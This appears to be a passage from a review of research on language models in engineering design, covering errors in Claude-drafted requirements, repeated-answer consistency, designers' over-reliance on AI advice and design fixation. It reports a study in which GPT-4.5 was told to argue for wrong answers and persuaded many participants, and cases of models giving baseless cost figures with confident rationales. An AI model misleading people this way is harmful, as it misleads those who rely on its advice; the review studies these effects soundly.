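Many of the prompts asked for parts of a document describing users' needs, which is written before engineers compare possible solutions and should leave those solutions open. One prompt asked for a very brief "Environmental" attribute. The experts had written that the vehicle must comply with US environmental regulations and international treaties. Claude wrote that it must operate from −20 to +60 °C and withstand sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather".

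The temperature range looks like the result of an analysis, but nothing in the prompt supports it. A team that accepted it would choose batteries, seals and lubricants to suit that range. The vehicle might then fail to start if the army sent it somewhere at −35 °C. If the vehicle was used only in mild weather, the army would have paid for cooling it didn't need. The team could also mistake the list for a complete one and not ask about salt water or humidity.

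Part of this mismatch comes from the prompt, which Topcu and colleagues acknowledge was vague. Claude reasonably read "environmental" as referring to operating conditions, while the experts read it as referring to environmental law. The misreading would still matter, because it leaves the legal requirement out of the document.

Another prompt asked about sharing data with other forces. The experts required the vehicle to pass on target data and contact a supporting gunship within 10 seconds each. Claude required it to exchange data with another unmanned platform over a distance of 10 km, and left out the gunship, although the background text had described it. A radio could meet Claude's requirement and still deliver the target data too late for the gunship to use.

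Across 35 prompts of this general type, more than half of the models' answers contained "shall" statements, the usual wording of a formal requirement. This count is a poor measure of the failure because the experts' passages also say the vehicle "shall" have a certain unit cost and "shall" fit in standard shipping containers. A better measure would be whether each requirement has a basis and belongs at that stage.

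### Numbers without a basis

The clearest errors involve costs. Each cost request was for a threshold (the worst acceptable value) and an objective (the value the buyer hopes for).

| Request | Experts: threshold / objective | Claude: threshold / objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one vehicle | $0.6 million / $0.5 million | $383 million / $351 million |
| Total cost of ownership | $3,500 million / $3,000 million | $25 million / $15 million |

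Claude's limit for one vehicle is more than 600 times the experts' and about 25 times the price of an M1 Abrams tank. Its limit for owning the whole fleet is less than a tenth of its limit for a single vehicle. The two totals cover different periods, 15 years for the experts and about five for Claude, but this difference explains little of the gap. In both answers, Claude specified which year's dollars it used, as an expert would, and gave a rationale.

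Design teams use cost limits to rule out concepts. With a limit of $383 million per vehicle, every concept passes, so the criterion doesn't separate good concepts from bad ones. With a limit of $25 million for the whole fleet, the army could buy about 41 vehicles at the experts' price and would have no money left to run them, so a team might discard sound concepts as unaffordable.

The test made such errors more likely. The background text contained no cost data, so a careful engineer would have replied that the question could not be answered yet. But the prompts required specific figures, and the background text prohibited phrases such as "as an AI language model", which may have discouraged warnings. The researchers also ran each prompt separately, so Claude did not have its first figure available when it produced the second. In a single conversation, the two figures might have been more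 consistent, though both could still have been wrong.

### Over-specification

Over-specification means adding demands that sound relevant but that the task doesn't need. One prompt asked for a performance measure for logistics, including maintenance. The experts chose operational availability, the share of time that the vehicle is fit for use:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time + waiting time for parts and support),

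with each term an average. They set a threshold of 0.80 and an objective of 0.95. Claude instead required the vehicle to operate for 96 hours without resupply, with an objective of 336 hours, or two weeks. Its rationale mentioned the same three quantities as the experts' formula but didn't connect them to the 96 hours.

The two requirements lead to different vehicles. Suppose one vehicle fails every 100 hours on average, takes 10 hours to repair and waits 90 hours for parts. Its availability is 100 / 200 = 0.5, far below the experts' threshold, but with a large enough fuel tank it could meet Claude's requirement. A second vehicle also fails every 100 hours but takes only 5 hours to repair and waits 10 hours for parts. Its availability is 0.87, which meets the experts' requirement, but it doesn't meet Claude's if it has to refuel every 12 hours. A designer who followed Claude would add fuel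 or batteries, and therefore weight, when the users may have needed a better supply of parts.

Some of the extra requirements were impossible to verify. For force protection, the experts required the mine-clearing vehicle to detect more than 95% of mines, which a team can test by burying mines and counting how many the vehicle finds. Claude wrote that the vehicle must prevent losses from "enemy attack, terrorism, accidents, natural disasters, disease, and exposure". No trial could show that it had done this, so the buyer and the manufacturer could argue indefinitely about whether it met the contract.

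Claude's extra detail was sometimes useful. When asked how the vehicle would reach the theatre of operations, Claude listed ships, aircraft, road transporters, rail and helicopters, while the experts mentioned only shipping containers. The researchers thought the list could prompt designers to consider vibration and shock early. They also found Claude's summary of the vehicle's military role passable.

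### What one teaching case can support

Topcu and colleagues report that the failure modes often occurred together, but they give a count only for the "shall" statements, so their examples show that such errors happen but not how often. The examples come from a single answer to each prompt, and the two people who coded the answers knew that a model had written them.

The study also judged Claude's work against a single set of documents. A team of specialists wrote it and the university approved it for teaching, but another team might have chosen different measures and limits. The researchers compare Claude's errors to those of a novice systems engineer, but the study had no comparison group of the engineers who would otherwise write such drafts. A firm deciding whether to use a model would need that comparison. There is some support from outside this case in a 2025 NASA report, cited by Marini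 and Krus (2026) in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, which found models' specifications for safety engineering incomplete and inaccurate.

Newer models had replaced all three by the time the study appeared. Topcu and colleagues predicted that baseless numbers and over-specification would be hard to eliminate, because they arise when a model draws on other documents instead of analysing the system itself. But a current model that can search the web could at least look up the price of a tank. Repeating the 52 prompts with a 2026 model would be a cheap way to test this prediction.

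The largest gap is that the researchers warn the errors could be difficult to detect but didn't ask any working engineers to look for them. Some of the errors are probably much easier to detect than others. Anyone who knows roughly what military vehicles cost would question the $383 million figure. A reader would notice the missing gunship only by checking the passage against the mission description, and would have nothing to check the −20 °C limit against.

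Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in the wider field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, which deals with systems that answer questions from scholarly literature, they write that the field still doesn't understand which errors experts notice and which they miss. Topcu and colleagues also didn't test the same errors in rough prose, so their study can't show that fluency hides them.

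### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

A designer who doubts an answer may ask the model again and take agreement as a good sign. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, such as recommending a launch angle of 45 degrees for a foam dart.

Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, measured how much ChatGPT-3.5's answers vary. In 25 separate conversations, they gave it a NASA student challenge to plan a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres and asked it to list the stakeholders, meaning the people, organisations, systems and surroundings that the design must take into account. They compared these lists with their own list of 12.

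On average, ChatGPT found 6.76 of the 12 stakeholders and missed 5.24. It also named 4.8 that were too specific for that stage, such as a particular NASA laboratory, but only 0.2 that were plainly wrong. The standard deviation was 1.56 for correct stakeholders and 2.72 for over-specific ones. Because the numbers found and missed always add up to 12, they must vary equally, so the researchers' remark that ChatGPT missed stakeholders as consistently as it found them adds no information.

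The averages do not separate the stakeholders ChatGPT missed in some conversations, which asking again might recover, from those it missed consistently. ChatGPT named NASA's administration and mission operations in every conversation, and the crew in roughly half. It never named the environment in which the mission would operate, although the prompt included environmental factors as possible stakeholders, and it consistently missed the US government, which funds NASA.

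If each conversation has an independent 50% chance of naming the crew, three conversations have an 87.5% chance of naming it at least once. More conversations will not add an item that the model never names. Merging the lists from three conversations can also leave up to about 14 over-specific entries for someone to remove. Some of the omissions are debatable, since many engineers count only people and organisations as stakeholders. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT reproduced that habit from its training texts.

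A study of software design from April 2026 separates the two properties more clearly. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw up the structure of two programs, one for hospital billing and one for a network of weather sensors. They worded each task in three ways and used three prompting methods: a plain request, a request with design rules, and a request with rules and examples of better and worse designs. With ten runs of each combination, they collected 540 diagrams and compared them with reference designs. They calculated stability as

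SI = 1 / (1 + variance between wordings + variance between runs),

so a model whose results never vary scores 1.

With plain requests, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 in both programs on every design principle and every standard design pattern that the researchers looked for. Because it left out the same things every time, its stability was 1, the maximum on the index.

Iftikhar and Rausch conclude that "stability did not guarantee correctness". When they gave Claude a plain request, its designs stayed much the same if they repeated the prompt but changed if they reworded it, which lowered its stability to 0.77. With design rules in the prompt its stability rose to 1, yet its diagrams of the sensor network contained none of the relationships in the reference design. Claude often left out the link between a component and the interchangeable rules that component was meant to use, such as the different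 ways of billing insured and self-paying patients.

The index is fairly coarse, since Claude also scored 1 with the examples even though its accuracy on the relationships in the billing program ranged from 0.33 to 0.47 depending on the wording. A doctoral student drew the reference designs and an expert from industry reviewed them, but a sound design of a different kind would have lost marks. The models tested were also small or older ones by April 2026. But newer models can repeat an omission too. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 checked a set of requirements 100 times and never flagged any of the unnecessary ones.

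How much a designer gains by asking a model the same question again depends on whether its errors vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent between runs. The majority of three answers will be right 78% of the time, and she can catch many of the rest by noticing that the answers differ. If another model always gives the same wrong answers to the same 30% of questions, asking three times is no better than asking once, and the answers will match even when they are wrong. To find those errors she needs a source that doesn't share them, such as a data sheet, a test or a colleague who knows the subject.

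## How far designers defer to a model's advice

The argument's third premise is that designers defer to the model even when its advice is bad. In experiments where the researchers knew which advice was wrong, people followed between about a sixth and nearly all of the wrong advice. In the largest set of experiments, people were hardest to mislead when they felt sure of their own answer and had already seen the adviser fail. But no published study appears to have given practising engineers wrong advice from a language model and counted how often they took it, so the evidence involves other people, other kinds of adviser or other tasks.

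### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that a person accepts. Its counterpart, under-reliance, is the share of sound advice that the person rejects:

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions given

under-reliance = sound suggestions rejected / sound suggestions given

Suppose a model makes 40 suggestions for the dart launcher, 30 sound and 10 unsound, and a designer accepts 27 of the sound ones and 6 of the unsound ones. Her acceptance rate is 33/40 = 82.5%. Her over-reliance, the share of unsound suggestions she accepts, is 6/10 = 60%, and her under-reliance, the share of sound suggestions she rejects, is 3/30 = 10%.

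The acceptance rate alone says nothing about how well she judges advice. Two colleagues could also accept 33 of the same 40 suggestions and do much better or much worse:

| Designer | Sound advice accepted (of 30) | Unsound advice accepted (of 10) | Acceptance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our designer | 27 | 6 | 82.5% | 60% | 10% |
| Careful colleague | 30 | 3 | 82.5% | 30% | 0% |
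| Careless colleague | 23 | 10 | 82.5% | 100% | 23% |

A measure of over-reliance can also mislead on its own, because a designer who rejects all advice scores zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice with one interface, and 77% and 65% with another. Both rates were about nine percentage points higher with the second interface, so participants were more willing to follow advice but no better at telling which advice to follow.

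A designer can accept a model's advice without being influenced by it, for example if they would have chosen the same fragile trigger anyway. Researchers can check for this by asking for an answer before showing the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time (95% confidence interval 22% to 49%). When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, they failed to take the correct advice 36% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose from 71% to 83% with the model, so people can benefit from a model on balance even when they over-rely on it.

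Physicians gave up a right answer in 8% of cases when the wrong advice had no supporting citation, and in 65% when it had one. This suggests that apparent evidence can make bad advice harder to resist, although the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways.

These measures work best when the advice is a single answer that people accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the conversational nature and complex text of language models complicate the traditional methods. A designer might take a model's design for an air launcher, replace the valve and keep the tube length without noticing that the length was a recommendation. A researcher would have to split the reply into separate recommendations and track what the designer did with each.

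The measures also require researchers to know which advice was wrong, but questions in conceptual design often have no established correct answer. Researchers could use only questions with a calculable answer, but those are the least typical of conceptual design. They could ask a panel of experts to judge the advice, though the experts may disagree. They could build every alternative for a dart launcher to see which advice was wrong, but doing so for an aircraft would cost too much.

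### Trusses, teams and brackets

Engineering researchers began studying reliance on AI before chatbots became common. The experiments below did not use language models, so the AI advisers could not defend their advice in conversation.

*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students improved trusses, which are frames of straight bars like those in many bridges. On each of 30 problems, a student chose the next change to make the truss stronger for its weight. The student then saw an AI's suggestion, accepted it or made any other change, and learned whether the final choice had helped. For half the students, 80% of the AI's suggestions were good in the first 20 problems and 20% in the last ten. For the other half, these rates were reversed. Nobody warned the students that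 the rate would change.

The students' own first choices averaged −36 and −34 in the two groups, on a scale from −100 to 100, so only about a third of those choices were good. Students would therefore have done well to follow the good AI almost always and the bad AI rarely. Chong and colleagues report correlations over the first 20 problems, but not how often students accepted each AI's good and bad suggestions, which would have measured over-reliance. Students who thought less of their own ability relied more on the bad AI at most stages of the task, but self-confidence had no clear relationship with reliance on the good AI. Actual ability had almost no correlation with reliance in either group (−0.03 and −0.04), so the more capable students did not rely noticeably less on the bad AI.

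Chong reports in *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* that students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly, but not when it performed well. When the AI's accuracy switched, students' confidence in themselves fell whether the AI had become better or worse. They seem to have misinterpreted the feedback, even though they received it after every problem.

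*Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) reports that students in the truss experiment were less likely to accept a suggestion when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. This seems to contradict the finding that less confident students relied more on the bad AI, but one analysis follows decisions from problem to problem while the other compares students' totals. A similar experiment with chess positions gave the more intuitive result that people who lose self-confidence may start to rely on poor advice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's mistakes and then depend on it more. The chess results fit that account better than the truss results do.

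In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave a deep-learning AI to teams whose members worked apart, and changed the design problem abruptly partway through. The AI improved the performance of low-performing teams before the change, but worsened that of high-performing teams both before and after it. One possible explanation is that advice of middling quality moves every team towards average performance.

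According to the paper's highlights, the AI also reduced the mental demand on members of high-performing teams and gave them "an illusion of success". That would fit over-reliance, since people who follow advice have less to work out for themselves. But according to the university's summary, high-performing teams suffered cognitive overload, which is hard to reconcile with lower mental demand. Worse results alone would not prove over-reliance, because advice can also distract people or take up their time.

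Nandy and colleagues came closest to deliberately giving people wrong advice in an engineering task. They showed 90 people pairs of jet engine brackets and asked which bracket in each pair was better. All had taken a university course in structural or solid mechanics, but most were students and only five were working professionals. They saw each bracket's shape, weight and deformation under load, along with a suggestion that supposedly came from an optimisation model, though the researchers had decided the suggestions themselves.

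To decide which bracket was better, the researchers sorted 381 real designs into ranks. The first rank held every design that no other design could beat on one criterion without being worse on another. They then removed those designs and repeated the process until every design had a rank. A suggestion was right if it named the bracket in the better rank, and arbitrary if both brackets had the same rank. The proportions imply that each person saw 15 right suggestions, 6 wrong ones and 9 arbitrary ones.

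The first experiment used two criteria, weight and deformation. The second added manufacturing time, and half its participants also saw a similar bracket as an example of what the model would suggest. The medians were as follows:

| | Two criteria | Three criteria | Three criteria with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Right advice rejected | 27% | 24% | 27% |
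| Arbitrary advice followed | 78% | 45% | 44% |

Nandy and colleagues conclude that participants used the advice too little when one bracket was better. But participants never chose without advice, so nobody knows what they would have chosen alone. Someone who ignored every suggestion and picked the better bracket 76% of the time would appear to follow 24% of the wrong advice and reject 24% of the right advice. Most figures in the table's first two rows are not far from 24%. When the researchers analysed single decisions, they found no reliable difference in participants' accuracy between decisions with right advice and those with wrong advice, so participants may have ignored most of the advice.

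Arbitrary suggestions make it possible to measure deference without knowing which design is better. If two brackets are equally good and the advice has no influence, people should agree with it about half the time. In the first experiment they agreed 78% of the time, particularly when one bracket was much lighter and the other much stiffer. Nandy and colleagues think participants used the suggestion to decide when weight and stiffness did not settle the choice. However, everyone appears to have received the same suggestion for each pair, so some of the agreement may reflect a preference for those nine brackets for other reasons. In the second experiment, which used a new selection of pairs, participants did not agree with the suggestions more than about half the time.

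Some of the choices marked wrong were also good engineering. The ranking gave each criterion equal weight, so several participants lost marks for putting strength first, which they did because the part was for an aircraft.

Participants estimated quite well how often the advice was right. In the first experiment, their median guess was 70%, and the true figure was 71%. But a designer can know how often the advice is right without knowing which suggestions are wrong.

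### Assistants that are always wrong

The strongest evidence on language models comes from psychology. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again.

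In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology undergraduates and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time, depending on the participant. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

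The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's first answer | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the bad adviser's apparent advantage among confident participants could easily be due to chance.

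Jones and colleagues report that, without feedback, the models flipped 89% of low-confidence beliefs and 44% of high-confidence ones. Those figures combine good and bad advisers. For the adviser that had always been wrong, they are 89% and 48%. Only the 48% measures over-reliance, because participants in the high-confidence experiment started with the right answer and the adviser always argued for the wrong one, whereas half of the final advice in the low-confidence experiment was true.

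Unsure participants also had little accuracy to lose. In the first experiment, they were right on 51% of the final questions before the conversation and 47% after it, both close to guessing. The greater harm may be overconfidence, since their average confidence on those questions rose from 21% to 76% with no gain in accuracy.

Participants relied heavily on the model from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, 83% of participants who disagreed with the model in their first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% when the adviser was human. All participants received feedback, and their reliance fell when the model was wrong half the time.

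Participants' stated trust also did not match their reliance on the advice. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer. A survey alone would have made them seem far more cautious than they were.

Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so the first result is weak evidence about highly experienced engineers.

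Several features of the experiments probably raised the figures. The researchers instructed the model to persuade people, whereas an ordinary assistant that gives bad advice has usually made an error. Participants had nothing to gain from being right, could not look anything up, and in the first experiment spent a little over a minute on each conversation. A designer could run a calculation or search for a data sheet. Checkable claims were harder for the model to defend. GPT-4.5 gave up its claim in 54% of conversations when it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles daily reaches half its tenth-day size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9).

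### Why conceptual design may resemble the no-feedback condition

In these experiments, feedback was immediate and unambiguous, but a designer who chooses a concept on a model's advice may wait months to learn whether it works. Tan and colleagues found that the aerospace firm discovered most early defects only during building and testing. By then, the designer may have asked the model hundreds of other questions, and she can no longer change how much she relied on it when choosing the concept.

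A designer may not learn from the eventual result whether the model's advice was good. If her air launcher performs poorly, the cause could be the working principle the model chose, a leaking seal or her own assembly. If she dropped a slingshot design because the model advised against it, she will probably never build it to find out whether it would have done better.

Designers therefore probably resemble the participants who received no feedback more than those who did. This is an inference, since nobody has repeated the experiment with engineers or with feedback that arrives late. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) provides some support. It reports that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards an AI's expressed confidence, and that immediate feedback on whether the decisions were correct reduced this effect.

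Even before the product is finished, designers can check a model's advice against what they already know. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants who received no feedback discussed questions they had been confident about. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. They could evidently detect some falsehoods unaided, but this did not make them more wary of the adviser in the fifth conversation. A designer might likewise reject a model's absurd cost estimate and then accept a temperature range that she cannot judge.

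A designer can also get early feedback from a rough calculation or a test shot. A later section covers which of these checks help.

### Scepticism among working designers

Professionals at work often seem more sceptical than the students in these experiments. Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, observed 18 pairs of software professionals, who averaged 11 years' experience, as they designed an app for finding bicycle parking on a campus. Each pair had 90 minutes and could use GPT-3.5 Turbo as much or as little as they liked. The sessions ran between September 2023 and February 2024.

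Eight pairs had the model draft parts of the design, five used it mainly to look things up, and three had it produce the whole design document. Two pairs did not use it for the design, and one of them searched a programming website instead. Even the least experienced pairs checked what the model wrote, and most participants compared its answers with the requirements or with their own work. One pair kept only three of the ten requirements that the model suggested. Another redrew one of the model's diagrams by hand and found mistakes that they had missed in the text.

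Some pairs also showed signs of deferring to the model. Three asked it to make a design decision for them, and one of the three adopted the programming framework it chose. Only three pairs asked for alternatives to the model's first answer, and Jackson and colleagues think early drafts sometimes cut exploration short.

The study shows that professionals looked for errors, but not how many they found. The researchers planted no wrong advice and did not count the errors that participants missed. The setting may also have encouraged checking, because participants talked through their work with a partner while the researchers recorded them. Engineers who work alone and unobserved may check less.

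In a survey of software engineers reported in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), most respondents rejected deploying a model's code without review, but they increasingly turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. This points to another form of reliance, in which an engineer checks every answer carefully but still gets her first options from the model. The usual measures would miss this because she has not accepted any wrong advice.

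People may also follow an AI they distrust, because their employer requires it. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese advertising company. An AI system, not a language model, scored each draft on how well the advertisement would probably perform. Designers had to revise a draft until its score beat that of the project's best current advertisement. They typically finished about nine designs a day.

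One designer said, "I don't trust the score itself". Another lost faith in the system when an image of the Earth exploding scored well in a campaign aimed at women. Both still worked to reach the threshold score, as the rules required. Ten of the 12 designers complained about the time they spent on small adjustments to reach it, and one admitted to using "non-essential strategies" when time was short. Some also found the score convenient, because with a winning score they didn't have to explain a design to the sales team.

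These interviews do not show over-reliance, since Ogawa and colleagues did not test whether the designs the score favoured were worse. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that developed the system. But the case shows why a designer's scepticism may not protect the product. If an engineering firm required every concept to pass a model's review, its engineers might change their concepts to pass even if they did not trust the review.

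Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of advice. *Shaping Trust Through System Design* (Liao, 2025) tested four versions of an assistant that used language models to criticise people's design ideas. The 56 online participants, none of them professional product or mechanical designers, reported more trust in versions that asked how they felt and responded warmly. More detailed criticism had a smaller and less certain effect. The finding about warmth is tentative, because a second analysis of the same data ranked it as the least important feature. The results also come from questionnaires about participants' attitudes, not from a record of whether they followed the assistant's criticism. The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that trust can predict people's behaviour poorly.

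### The missing experiment

There is very little evidence on practising engineers. Nandy and colleagues gave wrong advice on an engineering task, but to only five working professionals, and the adviser was simulated. Jones and colleagues used real language models, but mostly with undergraduates answering general questions. Jackson and colleagues studied experienced professionals using a language model, but the work was in software and the study did not include known errors. The physicians' study combined professionals, a language model and known errors, but diagnosing a patient is a different task from choosing a design concept.

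The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Topcu and colleagues have already identified errors in a model's planning documents for a military vehicle. Researchers could ask working systems engineers for their own cost limits and requirements, then show them the model's versions and record what they changed. Sixteen engineers who each judged six wrong passages would produce 96 decisions. If the engineers accepted the error in about half of them, the estimate of over-reliance would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The researchers would need more than sixteen engineers, however, because one person's six decisions are likely to be similar.

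## What using a model does to designers' own ideas and skills

The argument's fourth premise is that deferring to a model makes designs or designers worse. Some harm can occur even when the advice is sound. Suppose a model recommends compressed air for the dart launcher, and air is better than the slingshot our designer had in mind. She has not over-relied on the model, because its advice beat her own idea. But following it could leave her with fewer ideas of her own, since she may never think of flywheels. She also gets no practice in comparing principles, which could weaken the judgement she will need when the model is wrong.

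### How researchers measure design fixation

The usual test of whether an outside suggestion narrows a designer's ideas dates from 1991, when Jansson and Smith gave two groups the same design problem but showed only one group an example solution. Both groups produced about as many designs, but the group that had seen the example produced designs more like it. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, build on this method and use four measures:

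fixation score = features of the example repeated in a sketch / features marked in the example

fluency = number of sketches a participant draws

variety = (kinds of idea the participant draws − 1) / (kinds of idea all participants draw − 1)

originality = 1 − (other participants who draw the same kind of idea / all other participants)

Suppose 21 engineers see a slingshot with ten marked features and then sketch 11 kinds of launcher between them. One engineer draws four launchers of three kinds, so her fluency is 4 and her variety is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 0.2. If one of her four is an air launcher with the slingshot's grip and sight but none of its other marked features, its fixation score is 2/10 = 0.2. If five of the other 20 engineers also draw air launchers, her air launcher's originality is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

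A designer can have a low fixation score without exploring widely. If she ignores the slingshot and draws six nearly identical air launchers, her fixation score and her variety are both close to 0.

### More copying with an image generator

In May 2023, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design, including students of engineering, art and business, to sketch characters for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone had 20 minutes and saw an example, a cute robot with 14 features the researchers had identified in advance. Twenty worked without support, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney V4.

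The following figures convert the estimates from the researchers' statistical models into ordinary units, so they are approximate.

| | No support | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features copied per sketch (of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Kinds of idea per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The evidence is strongest for copying. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues put the probability that Midjourney increased copying at practically 100%, compared with 97% that it reduced originality, 86% that it reduced variety, and 76% that it reduced the number of sketches. They describe the fall in originality as negligible.

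Google Images led to almost as much copying as Midjourney, and the difference is well within the margin of uncertainty. Looking at pictures may therefore matter more than whether an AI made them. The Midjourney group probably drew fewer sketches because prompting took up some of the 20 minutes. When the researchers adjusted for the time people spent sketching, they found no clear reduction in the number of sketches.

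Midjourney users often took their prompts from the material they had been given. Of their 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the brief, and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a misspelling of it. Humanoid robots similar to the example appeared in 44% of the pictures. When a set of pictures contained more of the example's features, the next sketch tended to contain more of them too, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation doesn't prove that the pictures caused the copying, since someone who already planned to draw a robot would also ask for pictures of robots.

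The fixation score also misses some copying. One participant entered the prompt "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. The faces scored low for fixation because they had little in common with the example robot, but the participant had only swapped one example for another. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement".

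The experiment used an image generator, so it can't show whether designers fixate in the same way on text from a language model. A picture shows the shape of the ears and the number of legs, and a participant can copy all of it, while a written description leaves most of that open. But a sentence such as "a bottle of compressed air with a valve" specifies a launcher's working principle, which matters more in conceptual design than its appearance.

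### ChatGPT and students' confidence

A Delft University of Technology study, *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), did use a language model. The 35 participants, second-year students of user experience design (the design of interfaces and services), developed concepts for interactive shared spaces. One brief called for a meeting place for government, developers and citizens. Each student produced three concepts without AI and then three with ChatGPT 3.5, working at home over two weeks. The paper reports 214 concepts, although six per student would make 210.

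Two experienced designers rated the concepts for creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. The median rating was 3.25 without ChatGPT and 3.37 with it. When the researchers first averaged each student's three concepts, the median was 3.37 without ChatGPT and 3.29 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size can reliably detect only medium or large effects.

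Students rated their experience of the work lower when they used ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, the median fell from 4 to 3 for creative stimulation and for flow (being absorbed in the task), and from 3 to 2 for energy. The median for engagement stayed at 3, but engagement fell significantly when each student's two answers were compared. Most students still rated ChatGPT as useful for generating ideas.

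Students' confidence in coming up with creative ideas for the brief also fell, from a median rating of 4 both before the task and after working alone to 3 after using ChatGPT. However, the last two ratings concerned the concepts they had just developed, not their ability in general. A student who had pasted in one of ChatGPT's ideas could reasonably say she hadn't come up with it and still think herself creative. Four of the five students the researchers interviewed were more confident in the ideas they had developed without ChatGPT.

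The order of the tasks could explain part of these results. Every student developed three ideas unaided before using ChatGPT on the same brief. Tiredness and a shortage of fresh ideas would lower energy and flow with any tool. Krajcer and colleagues chose this order to keep ChatGPT's suggestions out of the unaided concepts, and acknowledge the problem. If half the students had started with ChatGPT, the researchers could have separated the effect of the tool from the effect of the order.

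The way students used ChatGPT raises a more direct concern about their judgement. Thirty of them mainly asked it for a detailed concept, often by entering the design question or the whole brief. Three of the five students interviewed struggled to explain important parts of concepts they had submitted, particularly those made with ChatGPT, and it is hard to judge a concept without being able to explain how people would use it.

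Krajcer and colleagues suggest that these effects could form a cycle in which relying on AI makes designers more passive, passivity weakens their sense of ownership and their confidence, and low confidence leads them to rely on AI more. They call this speculative, and their study did not test it. A test would have to follow students for longer and check whether those who lost the most confidence then used ChatGPT more.

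### Experiments in which AI helped

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Hou, Wang and colleagues report the two largest in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*. They divided graphic design into ideation, in which people tried out ideas, and implementation, in which people turned one idea into a finished piece. They randomly assigned participants to have an image generator in the first stage, the second, both or neither.

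In the first experiment, 192 students, 84 of them design majors, made a poster to promote a rural county in China. Professional designers rated the work from 1 to 7. Students who had Stable Diffusion only for ideation scored 1.3 points higher for the novelty of their initial designs than students with no AI. Design majors tried an average of 2.9 ideas when they used AI in ideation and 1.9 when they didn't. For other students, the averages were 2.3 and 1.6. The second experiment involved 120 professional designers and the newer Midjourney V6.1. AI raised the novelty of their initial designs by about 2.7 points, and they tried about twice as many ideas with it.

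Hou and colleagues conclude that AI reduced fixation in ideation for designers at every level of expertise. They inferred this from higher ratings and a larger number of ideas, rather than by counting features copied from an example. The ratings may also partly reflect polish, because an image generator produces a finished-looking picture and a person would have a rough sketch. In the second experiment, professionals who worked without AI throughout closed about 40% of the gap in novelty during implementation. But designers who had used AI only for ideation still finished about 1.6 points ahead, so polish alone doesn't explain the benefit.

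At the implementation stage, the results depended more on expertise. Among students who had AI only at this stage, non-design majors improved the novelty, relevance and complexity of their work significantly more than similar students without AI. Design majors showed no significant gain and took 57% longer. The professionals also showed no significant gain and took about 15 minutes longer.

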